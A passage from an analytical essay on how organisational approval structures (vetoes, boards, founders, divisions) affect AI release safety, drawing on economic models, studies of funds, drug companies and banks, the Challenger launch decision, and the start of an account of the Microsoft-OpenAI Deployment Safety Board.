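A veto has little effect if the person who holds it doesn't know when to use it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a model of this gap between formal and real authority. In it, a superior can overrule a subordinate, and both can spend effort finding out which project is best. When the superior has formal authority, her expected payoff is

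E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

Here E is the probability that the superior becomes informed, and B is what she gains from the project she likes best. The subordinate becomes informed with probability e, and the superior gets a fraction α of B if his favourite project goes ahead. The effort of becoming informed reduces her payoff by g(E). If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his proposal, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing or guessing.

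If a board is informed about one decision in five (E = 0.2) and its executives about nine in ten (e = 0.9), the board chooses using its own knowledge in 20% of cases and accepts the executives' proposal in 72%. In the other 8%, neither is informed and nothing happens. The executives therefore usually decide, even though the board has all the formal authority.

Several things push a part-time board further in this direction. Its members have other jobs, and Aghion and Tirole find that overloaded superiors endorse many projects that are bad for them. Superiors also investigate less when a decision is urgent because the product will soon be obsolete, as AI models tend to be. A subordinate whose aims differ enough from his superior's has a reason to tell her less, because she is more likely to overrule him if she is better informed. A board that relies on company briefings may therefore get the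 least information when it disagrees most with management. Stelling and colleagues found even this kind of oversight, by a board-level risk committee, in only three of the twelve frameworks they examined.

An uninformed board can still use its formal authority. Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote that if some projects would harm the superior, and the subordinate can show her verifiable evidence, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled those projects out. This puts the burden of proof on him. Directors who can't evaluate a virology test can likewise insist on seeing the results and having someone independent confirm them. Their position is much weaker if the launch goes ahead unless they object, because they would then have to find the problem themselves.

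### Shared responsibility

Adding people to a decision can reduce how thoroughly each person investigates. Aghion and Tirole show this for several superiors who share the benefit of good oversight equally. Each bears the full burden of her own investigation but gets only a share of the benefit, and she may expect another superior to do the work. Suppose a lone overseer would find it worthwhile to become informed about half of all releases, and the burden of investigating rises with the square of the effort. If two overseers share the benefit and the subordinate's effort stays the same, each becomes informed about only 20% of releases. The chance that at least one is informed falls from 50% to 36%, and with five overseers it is about 32%.

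This result depends on how much effort it takes to become informed. If learning a little is easy and learning a lot is very hard, several people who each do a little can together know more than one person. The result also treats oversight as a matter of weighing burdens against benefits, whereas a real objector may have to delay colleagues' work and annoy the chief executive while everyone else says yes. Such pressure probably weakens the motive further.

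The usual reply is to give a named person the power to stop a release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that every consequential decision needs an identifiable owner, to avoid the "diffused responsibility" of a committee. The owner needs information, independence and time as well as authority. Someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch should challenge the decision before it is final, and the company should record whether it accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. The paper also proposes leaving challengers' names out of the public summary, so that junior staff can object without being punished.

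In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate puts more effort into finding things out when nobody can overrule him. This suggests that a safety team has less reason to look for the next problem if leadership often sets its warnings aside, and that a veto leadership can't take back would restore that reason. But leadership would lose control, and the team may hold back models that the company could safely have released.

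A named veto-holder can also become too cautious, because people will blame this person for a disaster but rarely notice a harmless model that was withheld. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients, and they want reviews to judge how someone made a decision instead of how it turned out. They also accept that existing theory doesn't establish whether their proposals will work. Their case is strongest when the named person is added to a second review. If a company replaced two independent reviewers with one named person of the same ability, unsafe approvals would rise from 9% to 30%, unless the clearer responsibility made that person much more careful.

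### Predictions for the three structures

A consensus-seeking structure should produce the fewest unsafe approvals and the most needless delays, provided the veto-holders gather their own evidence and see every risky release. If they all depend on one report, the structure should behave much like a single decider with a longer approval process.

In a founder-centric structure, the company's error rates are the founder's own, and no second veto offsets a change in the founder's mood. A founder who becomes keener to ship will approve more models, both safe and unsafe. Sole responsibility gives the founder a strong motive to investigate, but a founder who runs several businesses may have little time to do so, in which case real authority moves to whoever writes the briefing.

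Under a divisional structure, the result depends heavily on whether the central function can refuse a release. If it can only comment, each division decides alone, and a model that one division turns down may reach the public through another. With two such divisions, 51% of unsafe releases go ahead, as under the "either of two is enough" rule. If the central function has a veto but learns about the model from the division, the figure is closer to the 26% for a reviewer who copies. Divisions also have a reason to tell the central function less when they expect it to object.

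The burden of proof could matter more than all of these differences. Reviewers who approve a release unless they can show it is dangerous will approve more releases, both safe and unsafe. If two such reviewers each have a veto and each independently approves 60% of unsafe releases, 36% will get through, compared with 30% for a single decider who approves 30%. A company with more vetoes therefore doesn't necessarily have a stricter approval process.

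Nobody knows p or q for any AI company, and they are hard to estimate because there is no way to observe whether an unreleased model would have caused harm. The theory also treats approval as a yes-or-no decision, although companies often choose a restricted release, and we can't use it to judge how much a particular founder or division head cares about safety. Evidence on whether real organisations behave as Sah and Stiglitz predicted comes from other industries, beginning with management scholar Felipe Csaszar's 2012 test on mutual funds, which *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) cites.

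## What has been measured in investment funds, drug companies and banks

Testing the theory of approval rules requires knowing which projects an organisation approved and rejected, how good they turned out to be, and who had to agree. AI companies publish little of this, so the closest statistical evidence comes from industries with better records. Investment funds report what they own, cancer researchers publish their drug trials, and banks disclose who manages their risks.

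Even with good records, it is hard to tell what caused what. Suppose companies release fewer unsafe models when their safety chief can veto a launch. The veto may be the reason, or careful companies may be more likely to grant one. In the second case, giving a reckless company's safety chief a veto would change little. Economists call this problem selection, and it affects every result below to some degree.

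### Investment funds

Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, examined 153,457 stock purchases by 609 American mutual funds between late 2004 and early 2007. Csaszar and an assistant read descriptions of the funds by the research firm Morningstar and sorted the funds by who had to agree to a purchase.

A purchase counted as bad if the stock did worse over the next quarter than the average stock the fund might have bought. A good stock that the fund passed over counted as a missed opportunity. Csaszar added up the size of these errors for each fund and compared the totals with those of 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the same stocks. In the table, a score of zero means the fund did as well as chance, and a higher score means more or larger errors.

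| Who must agree to a purchase | Funds | Stocks bought per quarter | Bad purchases | Missed good stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of several managers | 52 | 26.1 | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| A single manager | 324 | 15.3 | 0.15 | −0.17 |
| All of several managers | 233 | 15.9 | 0.10 | −0.12 |

As Sah and Stiglitz predicted, funds where any manager could buy alone made more bad purchases and missed fewer good stocks than funds where all managers had to agree. Both differences in error scores were about 0.15 points after Csaszar controlled for the funds' size, risk and type of investment. That is a sizeable effect for stock picking. Csaszar estimates that reducing one kind of error by 0.15 points would raise an annual return of 10% to 11.3%.

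However, single managers did not differ significantly from groups that had to agree. This comparison is the most relevant to a founder and a consensus-seeking committee, so the study provides only weak evidence that the committee is stricter. The study is more informative about divisions that can each launch on their own, which resemble the funds where any one manager could buy.

None of the structures reduced errors overall. For each one, the two scores add up to roughly zero, so the approval rule changed which mistakes the funds made but not how well they picked stocks. Structure and the control variables together explained only about 1% of the variation in bad purchases. Csaszar argues that structure should matter more where outcomes depend less on luck. That seems plausible for AI releases, but we can't confirm it from a study of stock picking.

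The study's main weakness is how it classified the funds. If a description named several managers and didn't explain how they worked together, Csaszar assumed that all of them had to agree. Some of these groups may have deferred to one senior person. The records are also unreliable. Patel and Sarkissian (2012), in *To Group or Not to Group?*, found that Morningstar and another standard database disagreed about funds' management structures in an average of 20% of cases a year. Random classification mistakes usually make differences look smaller than they are, so the true effect of the approval rule could be larger.

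Selection is less of a problem here than in most industries. A dollar lost on a bad stock costs a fund as much as a dollar missed on a good one, so managers have little reason to choose a structure that avoids one error more than the other. Csaszar also points out that structure made no difference to errors in selling, although managers who were cautious about buying would presumably have been cautious about selling too. This second argument is weaker, because fund managers told Csaszar that they often sell semi-automatically, for example when a price falls below a set level, so their caution might affect purchases without showing up in sales.

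Elsewhere, one error is often much worse than the other, which gives companies a reason to choose a structure that makes the worse error less likely. Csaszar mentions that IBM, when it mainly sold mainframe computers, let any department veto a project started anywhere in the company. The paper describes this as typical of firms in stable markets, where a bad project could disrupt a business that already works well. If so, IBM may have allowed vetoes because it was already cautious, and the vetoes may be only part of the reason it acted cautiously. An AI company could likewise give its safety team a veto because it is already cautious.

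The best structure also seems to depend on the kind of information involved. *Organizational Diseconomies in the Mutual Fund Industry* found that centralised funds did better with companies that investors can judge from "hard" information, such as figures, while decentralised funds did better where the information was "soft", such as personal impressions. By analogy, a central release committee may handle test scores well but miss a tester's sense that a model is behaving oddly, which is a reason to let testers speak to the committee directly.

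Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers* reported on a study in which teams with more equal members earned higher returns than hierarchical ones. This is consistent with Csaszar's finding that the structures performed equally well overall, because a team can share power equally without giving each member a veto.

### Drug companies

Drug development is closer to AI development because a company tests a product in stages and decides after each stage whether to continue. Phase I trials are small and mainly check whether a drug is safe. Phase II trials have up to a few hundred patients and also test whether the drug works, and Phase III trials may have thousands.

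In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. Established companies developed 139 of them. The other 96 came from young companies with annual revenues of $30 million or less, which typically had one or two drugs in development.

Guedj and Scharfstein expected the young companies to be too reluctant to stop. In their model, a company should continue to Phase II only if

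pX − I ≥ A,

where p is the chance that the trial succeeds, X is what success would be worth, I is the cost of the trial, and A is what the company could get for the drug if it stopped. But the managers of a one-drug company may lose their jobs or much of the value of their expertise if they abandon it. If continuing is worth an extra b to them personally, they go ahead whenever

pX − I + b ≥ A.

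Suppose success is worth $100 million, the trial costs $20 million, and the company could sell the unfinished drug for $5 million. It should continue only if the chance of success is at least 25%. If the managers value continuing at an extra $10 million, they will go ahead at 15%. This extra value, b, can also represent over-optimism about the drug. In a large company, senior managers choose among many drugs and have less reason to favour any particular one.

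The results broadly fit this prediction, especially for young companies with at least $30 million in cash:

| | Established companies | Young companies with less cash | Young companies with more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of those, moved to Phase III within three years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |
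| Share of all Phase I drugs that did both | 16% | 13% | 2% |

The young companies' drugs also did worse in Phase II. On average, tumours shrank in about 6% of their patients, compared with 12% for established companies. This difference was not statistically significant in a simple comparison of the trials that started promptly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eventually approved 8.5% of the young companies' drugs that reached Phase II within two years, compared with 28.6% of the established companies' drugs that did so.

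Guedj and Scharfstein found little support for the idea that the young companies were sensibly taking bigger gambles. Their results barely changed when they accounted for how novel a drug was and how large its market might be. The young companies' successful drugs also earned less, with average first-year sales of about $13 million, compared with $100 million for established companies' drugs, though only seven of the young companies' drugs reached the market.

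Still, a lower bar for continuing can't explain everything in the table. Only 8% of the young companies' drugs reached Phase III, half the share at established companies. If both kinds of company had started with equally good drugs, the young ones would have taken more weak drugs into Phase II, but just as large a share of their drugs should have reached Phase III. The young companies probably started with weaker drugs or ran their trials less well. Guedj and Scharfstein cite a 2003 study by Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira that found a similar pattern and attributed it to large companies' experience. *A Breath of Fresh Air?* (2009), an analysis of more than 3,000 drug projects, also stresses that companies choose which compounds to test partly for commercial reasons, so the drugs that enter trials at different companies may not be comparable.

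The finding about cash is based on only 31 drugs, and a few more successes among them would have changed it considerably. Guedj and Scharfstein suggest that young companies may raise more money when investors value the whole industry highly, which leaves managers free to continue with weak drugs. AI developers have also raised a lot of money from enthusiastic investors, so a similar effect is possible.

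For AI companies, Guedj and Scharfstein's study suggests that a developer that depends on its next flagship model will find it harder to drop that model than a company with many other products would. Having many products makes dropping a model easier only if the people who choose among those products make the decision. If the model's own team decides, it has the same reason to continue as the managers of a one-drug company. A good fallback also makes stopping easier. OpenAI had one when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, because it could keep using the base model for later versions.

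The comparison with AI companies is limited because Guedj and Scharfstein mostly measured whether drugs worked, so their results are about abandoning weak projects more than delaying dangerous ones. Also, a drug company that is too eager to continue still has to convince the FDA before selling a drug, whereas an AI company usually decides for itself whether to release a product.

### Banks

The research on banks comes closest to asking whether a strong internal safety function prevents harm. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They built an index of the strength and independence of each bank's risk management from six facts:

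- whether the bank had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether this person was an executive officer
- whether this person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how this person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits during the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. An increase of one standard deviation in the index went with about 11% lower tail risk. From 1995 to 2010, the difference was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method. The average bank's shares fell by 4.7% on its worst days, so even the largest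 of these estimates amounts to only about 0.6 percentage points.

Share prices are also only indirect evidence about the decisions that a risk manager might have stopped. Ellul and Yerramilli did look at one such decision, how many risky mortgage securities a bank held during the crisis. Banks with stronger risk management seemed to hold fewer, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted more fully for bank size.

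It is also unclear which part of the index matters. During the crisis, the quality of the board's oversight seemed to explain most of the difference in tail risk, while the risk officer's relative pay was more closely linked to profits. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither had a significant effect on its own. So an AI company couldn't tell from this study whether to promote its head of safety or put more experts on its board.

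Ellul and Yerramilli took the problem of selection seriously, and some of their evidence points to it. Banks that suffered badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the next decade, and they didn't strengthen it more than other banks did. This suggests that some banks had a lasting preference for risk, which led them both to take more of it and to give their risk managers less power.

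The link between stronger risk management and lower tail risk remained when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes such lasting differences. But a new chief executive who wants less risk might promote the risk officer and cut back risky lending in the same year. To rule this out, they predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of a similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, and the link remained. But this method works only if the changes at similar banks were not connected to a bank's later risk in any other way, and banks of the same size may well have faced the same regulators and business opportunities. Ellul and Yerramilli cautiously conclude that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't entirely explain their results.

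The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking reform after the crisis, allowed a better test. It required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. A bank just above a threshold had to comply whether or not it was cautious, so researchers could compare it with a similar bank just below. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) found that neither requirement reduced risk near these thresholds. Risk fell after the law passed, but according to Drexel LeBow, one of the researchers' business schools, banks' greater attention to risk was unrelated to the two requirements.

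The evidence is weaker for risk officers than for committees. In a later summary of the work, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2023) wrote that too few banks had between $20 billion and $80 billion in assets to compare banks on either side of the higher threshold. The evidence on risk officers therefore relies on comparing how risk changed over time at banks that had to appoint one and banks that did not have to.

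These findings make selection a more likely explanation for at least part of what Ellul and Yerramilli found. But the two studies measured different things. The law required a bank to have a risk officer, whereas the index also covered the officer's rank and pay. By 2008, every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a risk officer, so having one no longer distinguished one bank from another. They also suggested that some banks may appoint risk managers to satisfy regulators without giving them real power. A law that only required AI companies to appoint a head of safety might fail for the same reason. It is unclear whether a law that also gave this person a veto would do better, because the evidence that rank matters comes from banks that chose to give their risk managers high rank.

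### Founders

Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, compared founders who ran large American companies with hired chief executives between 2008 and 2012. They define overconfidence as overrating one's own abilities, judgement or prospects and underestimating risk. Founders used fewer negative words on Twitter and in calls with investors, and the companies' performance didn't appear to explain the difference. Founders were more likely to issue earnings forecasts that turned out too high, and they handled their stock options as if they thought their companies' shares were underpriced.

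Cheerful language could just be salesmanship, so the forecasts, which proved wrong, are more convincing evidence of overconfidence. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) compared measures based on options and earnings forecasts with detailed assessments of chief executives' personalities. Executives who scored high on these measures tended to have many of the traits traditionally associated with overconfidence, but also lower general ability. Some of what looks like overconfidence may therefore be ordinary poor judgement.

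Selection matters here too, since confident people may be more likely to start companies. But predicting how a founder will behave doesn't require knowing where the confidence came from.

A larger problem is that Lee and colleagues compared founders with hired executives, while a founder-centric structure depends on control. A founder whom the board can dismiss may behave quite differently from one with a majority of the votes. *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?*, a survey of Chinese chief executives, provides limited evidence on this. It found that founders took more risks than hired executives, but that the difference was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board. If formal power made founders more reckless, one would expect a larger difference there. However, chairing a board gives a founder much less control than owning most of the votes.

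Research on company performance doesn't settle the matter either. *Til Death Do Us Part* (2022) describes considerable disagreement about whether founders help or harm the companies they run. Overconfidence about earnings also doesn't imply overconfidence about safety, since a founder could overestimate next year's sales and still be very worried about what a model might do.

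## The Challenger launch decision, 1986

Unlike the studies of funds, drug companies and banks, which compare many organisations, the record of the space shuttle Challenger follows a single decision as people argued over it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. NASA's contractor Morton Thiokol had built the motors of the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints with rubber rings called O-rings. In the freezing weather that morning, the rings in one joint failed to seal, and hot gas burned through the side of the right booster.

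The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), or Rogers Commission, took sworn testimony from nearly everyone who mattered to the decision. NASA had a consensus-seeking structure in which the contractors and each level of its own management had to declare the shuttle ready, and all of them did.

### Seven reviews of one booster

NASA's flight readiness review started with the contractors (Level IV), who certified in writing that their parts were fit to fly. Project managers at NASA's centres (Level III) reviewed those certificates first, followed by the shuttle programme manager in Houston (Level II) and, about two weeks before launch, the associate administrator for space flight (Level I). A mission management team took over for the last 48 hours and met a day before launch to deal with anything new.

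A chart in the Rogers Commission hearings lists seven reviews of the boosters before that last meeting. The table also shows what each level knew about an argument over the O-rings the night before the launch.

| Review | Chair | Knowledge of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | A senior vice-president | Thiokol's senior managers took part |
| Motor and booster assembly projects | Project managers | The motor project's manager took part |
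| Booster project | Lawrence Mulloy | Took part |
| Shuttle projects at Marshall Space Flight Center | Stanley Reinartz | Took part |
| Marshall centre board | William Lucas | Heard that Thiokol had raised a concern and then resolved it |
| Level II | Arnold Aldrich | None |
| Level I | Jesse Moore | None |

A launch went through seven reviews, but each level saw mainly what the level below had passed up, so the reviewers tended to make the same mistakes. In February 1985, for example, Marshall's managers received an 18-page analysis of O-ring damage, which warned that cold made leaks more likely. The Rogers Commission found that by the time the analysis reached Level I, it was a one-page chart that didn't mention temperature. The readiness papers for Challenger's last flight did not mention the O-ring problem.

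Mulloy, who was responsible for the boosters, could also decide whether a known problem would delay a flight. In July 1985, after a flight on which one O-ring had never sealed, he placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle, which required NASA to resolve the problem or justify flying with it. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. NASA's rules required project offices to tell Level II about launch constraints, but neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of this one.

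In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. One of them, Brian Russell, explained, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he rejected the request, but that the staff who ran the system closed the problem by mistake and that this kept it out of Challenger's readiness review. That explanation seems incomplete, because the final closing entry is dated 23 January, eight days after the Level I review.

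### The night before the launch

On 27 January, the mission management team postponed that day's launch to the next morning because of crosswinds. Thiokol's engineers in Utah then learned how cold the night in Florida would be. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C).

Thiokol's staff explained their worries to managers at Marshall in a first call at 5:45 pm Florida time. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects, thought that Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested warning Aldrich. His superior, Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

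The main call began at 8:45 pm, with 34 people at three sites. The engineers' argument was mostly about timing. When a booster ignites, pressure bends the joint and opens a small gap, and the O-ring has to spring into it within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiffer and responds more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal specialists, compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. In a 1985 test, an O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

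The flight record seemed less clear. On the 53°F flight, hot gas had leaked past the first of the two O-rings in a joint and turned the grease behind that ring jet black. But someone on the call pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the leak on the colder flight had been much worse. When NASA's staff asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

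The existing flight data linked O-ring damage to cold, but the managers compared only the flights with damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. According to the Rogers Commission, O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of finding damage on all four of the coldest flights would have been less than half a percent. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had compared the flights with and without damage, so the engineers had a sound argument but lacked the best evidence for it.

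Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, ended the presentation by recommending against a launch below 53°F. Mulloy then asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, for his recommendation, and Kilminster also declined to support launching. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and later testified that such a rule might have kept the shuttle on the ground until April. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch over the contractor's objection.

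Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but Thiokol's staff stayed off the line for about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson again argued against launching, using a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot. As Boisjoly remembered it, no engineer spoke in favour of the launch. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager there, then said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, made the final decision without polling the engineers.

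At about 11 pm, Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Thiokol's managers now reasoned that the first O-ring could lose three times the material lost on the worst earlier flight and still seal, and that the second would seal if the first failed. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly thought he had already done all he could.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz after the call. Reinartz believed NASA had qualified the motor for 40°F to 90°F, and McDonald asked how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was still 55°F.

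Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 pm to discuss the weather facing the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later said that the matter had been settled at his level and that no launch rule required him to report it. At 5 am, he and Reinartz told Lucas that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that everyone now agreed to launch. Lucas didn't pass this on, because he was outside the reporting line from Reinartz to Aldrich and Moore.

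Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch, and the launch director, Gene Thomas, said he would not have launched below 53°F. Both men had an obvious reason to say this after the disaster, but the Rogers Commission also thought it highly unlikely that the senior officials would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

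### How the burden of proof moved

Thiokol's managers told NASA at 11 pm that the evidence about cold was inconclusive. That was treated as a reason to launch, although in a normal readiness review it would have been a reason to wait, because the contractor had to show that its hardware was ready. Boisjoly recalled a colleague saying it was "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund said that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to Marshall, and that he only realised days later that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready."

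The engineers could hardly have met that standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that even on Challenger, five of the joints did not fail. An engineer who predicted that all the joints would fail would have been wrong, even though the launch was a catastrophe.

Something similar happened the next morning with Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, the part of the shuttle that carried the crew. Ice covered much of the launch tower, and Rockwell's engineers didn't know where it would fly when the engines ignited. Robert Glaysher, a Rockwell vice-president, said he told NASA that the company "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich remembered a milder statement, that Rockwell would not give an unqualified approval, and noted that Glaysher had not asked NASA to stop. The commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous and concluded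 that ice did not cause the accident. But it also thought NASA seemed to be asking a contractor to prove the launch was unsafe. If approval had required a clear statement that the launch was safe, either version of Rockwell's statement would have been enough to stop it.

Thiokol had a working veto, since Hardy had said he would not launch against its advice. The company gave it up within about an hour. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him. Even so, Thiokol depended on NASA's business, and Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the motor contract to a competitor if the company didn't solve the O-ring problem in time. A veto is weaker when its holder depends commercially on the party that wants to go ahead. The same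 could apply to a company that partners with an AI developer or tests its models for a fee.

### Accepted damage or a management override

The engineers who designed the joint had expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings. After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. By 1984, Thiokol had calculated that such erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. A test ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, which left a margin of about 5%, so NASA accepted some erosion and kept flying.

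In April 1985, hot gas eroded 0.171 inches of a ring in a nozzle joint, a different joint at the end of the booster. The ring never sealed. The backup ring held, though gas eroded it too. NASA blamed a weak preflight leak test and raised the test pressure. But higher pressure could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. After NASA adopted the highest pressure for the nozzle joints, rings in those joints had problems on 88% of flights, up from 56% at the previous pressure.

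The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Engineers found unexpected damage, studied it, judged it acceptable and flew again. The next time, they compared the damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the design, which allowed for none. Nobody had to decide to take a large risk, because each step was small and supported by an analysis. An AI company could come to accept more risk in the same way if it compared each model's dangerous abilities only with those of the previous model.

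Journalists and many other readers concluded from the commission's report that managers under schedule pressure had broken rules, overridden their engineers and hidden the dispute from their superiors. Vaughan initially agreed. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she describes choosing Challenger as an example of organisational misconduct, then checking the three most controversial supposed rule violations against NASA's own procedures and finding that all three complied. After working through a much larger archive, she concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct".

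The documents support her account of the years before the launch. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a detailed history of the erosion and openly recommended continuing to fly. People who are hiding a problem don't usually do that. Engineers who later opposed the launch had also accepted earlier flights. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying at temperatures within past experience, and in December McDonald signed the request to close the O-ring problem.

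Her explanation works less well for the night before the launch. Thiokol's engineers had not come to see the danger as normal. Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 of "a catastrophe of the highest order", and his colleague Robert Ebeling began an October memo with "HELP!" On 27 January, four managers overruled them without new test results. At least one of the supposed rule violations was also real, because the Rogers Commission cites the rule that project offices had to report launch constraints to Level II.

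Good evidence points to schedule pressure across the shuttle programme. NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990 but had managed only nine in 1985, and the Rogers Commission thought it could not have achieved the 15 scheduled for 1986. Mulloy's remark about April suggests that the schedule was on his mind. However, the commission found no sign that anyone outside NASA had pushed for the launch, and NASA had called off a launch because of wind on the same day Mulloy made his remark. Its managers would evidently accept a delay for a hazard they recognised, which fits Vaughan's account better than the view that they were determined to launch whatever the risk.

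The two accounts are also closer than they seem. Vaughan told Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that outside pressures "trickle down through the organisation in very subtle and insidious ways". On this view, the schedule mattered mainly because it shaped what managers accepted as sufficient evidence. Most plausibly, years of accepted damage made the managers confident in the joint, and a customer's displeasure and a reversed burden of proof then overcame the objections of people who had lost that confidence. A rule against overriding engineers would have dealt only with the second problem. To deal with the first, NASA also needed someone to hold each flight to the original standard.

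### An authority outside the schedule

NASA's safety staff might have done this, but they had almost no part in the decision. Nobody invited a safety representative to the teleconference. At Marshall, the head of safety and quality reported to the director who oversaw the hardware's development. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety overall, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. After the accident, NASA followed the commission's recommendation and set up a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's chief, the Administrator.

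That did not prevent a similar accident in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had broken off on earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Vaughan wrote most of the chapter of the official investigation report that compares the two accidents. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises her view that political and engineering decisions had twice combined to cause disaster, and that poor communication between the layers of NASA's hierarchy, which she calls "structural secrecy", made matters worse.

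The Columbia investigators found that the safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money, and that the programme's managers, who were responsible for costs and dates, could also waive technical requirements. They recommended a separate technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or budget. It would control the technical requirements, have sole power to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint. NASA responded by creating an independent technical authority under its chief engineer.

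There is little evidence on how well this worked. SpaceRef published a review of the shuttle's return to flight that praised NASA's working-level staff but found that leadership failings had made the effort longer and more expensive than necessary. These findings concern NASA's management more than the new authority. Vaughan warned that money and schedule pressures remained and that accidents tend to recur under such conditions.

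A 2006 launch tested this arrangement. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against flying the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned parts of the tank's foam. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They recorded their objections but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, but that is only weak evidence that Griffin was right, since a risky launch can succeed by luck. Feynman had compared NASA's reliance on past successes to Russian roulette for this reason. The objectors were independent but had no veto. Unlike Moore in 1986, however, Griffin knew about the objections when he approved the launch.

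## The joint Microsoft and OpenAI safety board, 2021 to 2023

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint board to review new AI models for safety. By several accounts, the board had no chance to raise objections before Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on users in India in late 2022. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, allegedly told a colleague that another model didn't need the board's review.

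Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and planned to use its technology in many products, including the search engine Bing. OpenAI built the models, but Microsoft could release them to customers.

### How the board worked

Microsoft (2023) described the Deployment Safety Board in a document for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the board's procedures in 2021, well before any law required a safety review, because they expected to need a thorough one before releasing new models. They agreed on levels of ability at which a model was supposed to go to the board for review before its first release or its use in a product.

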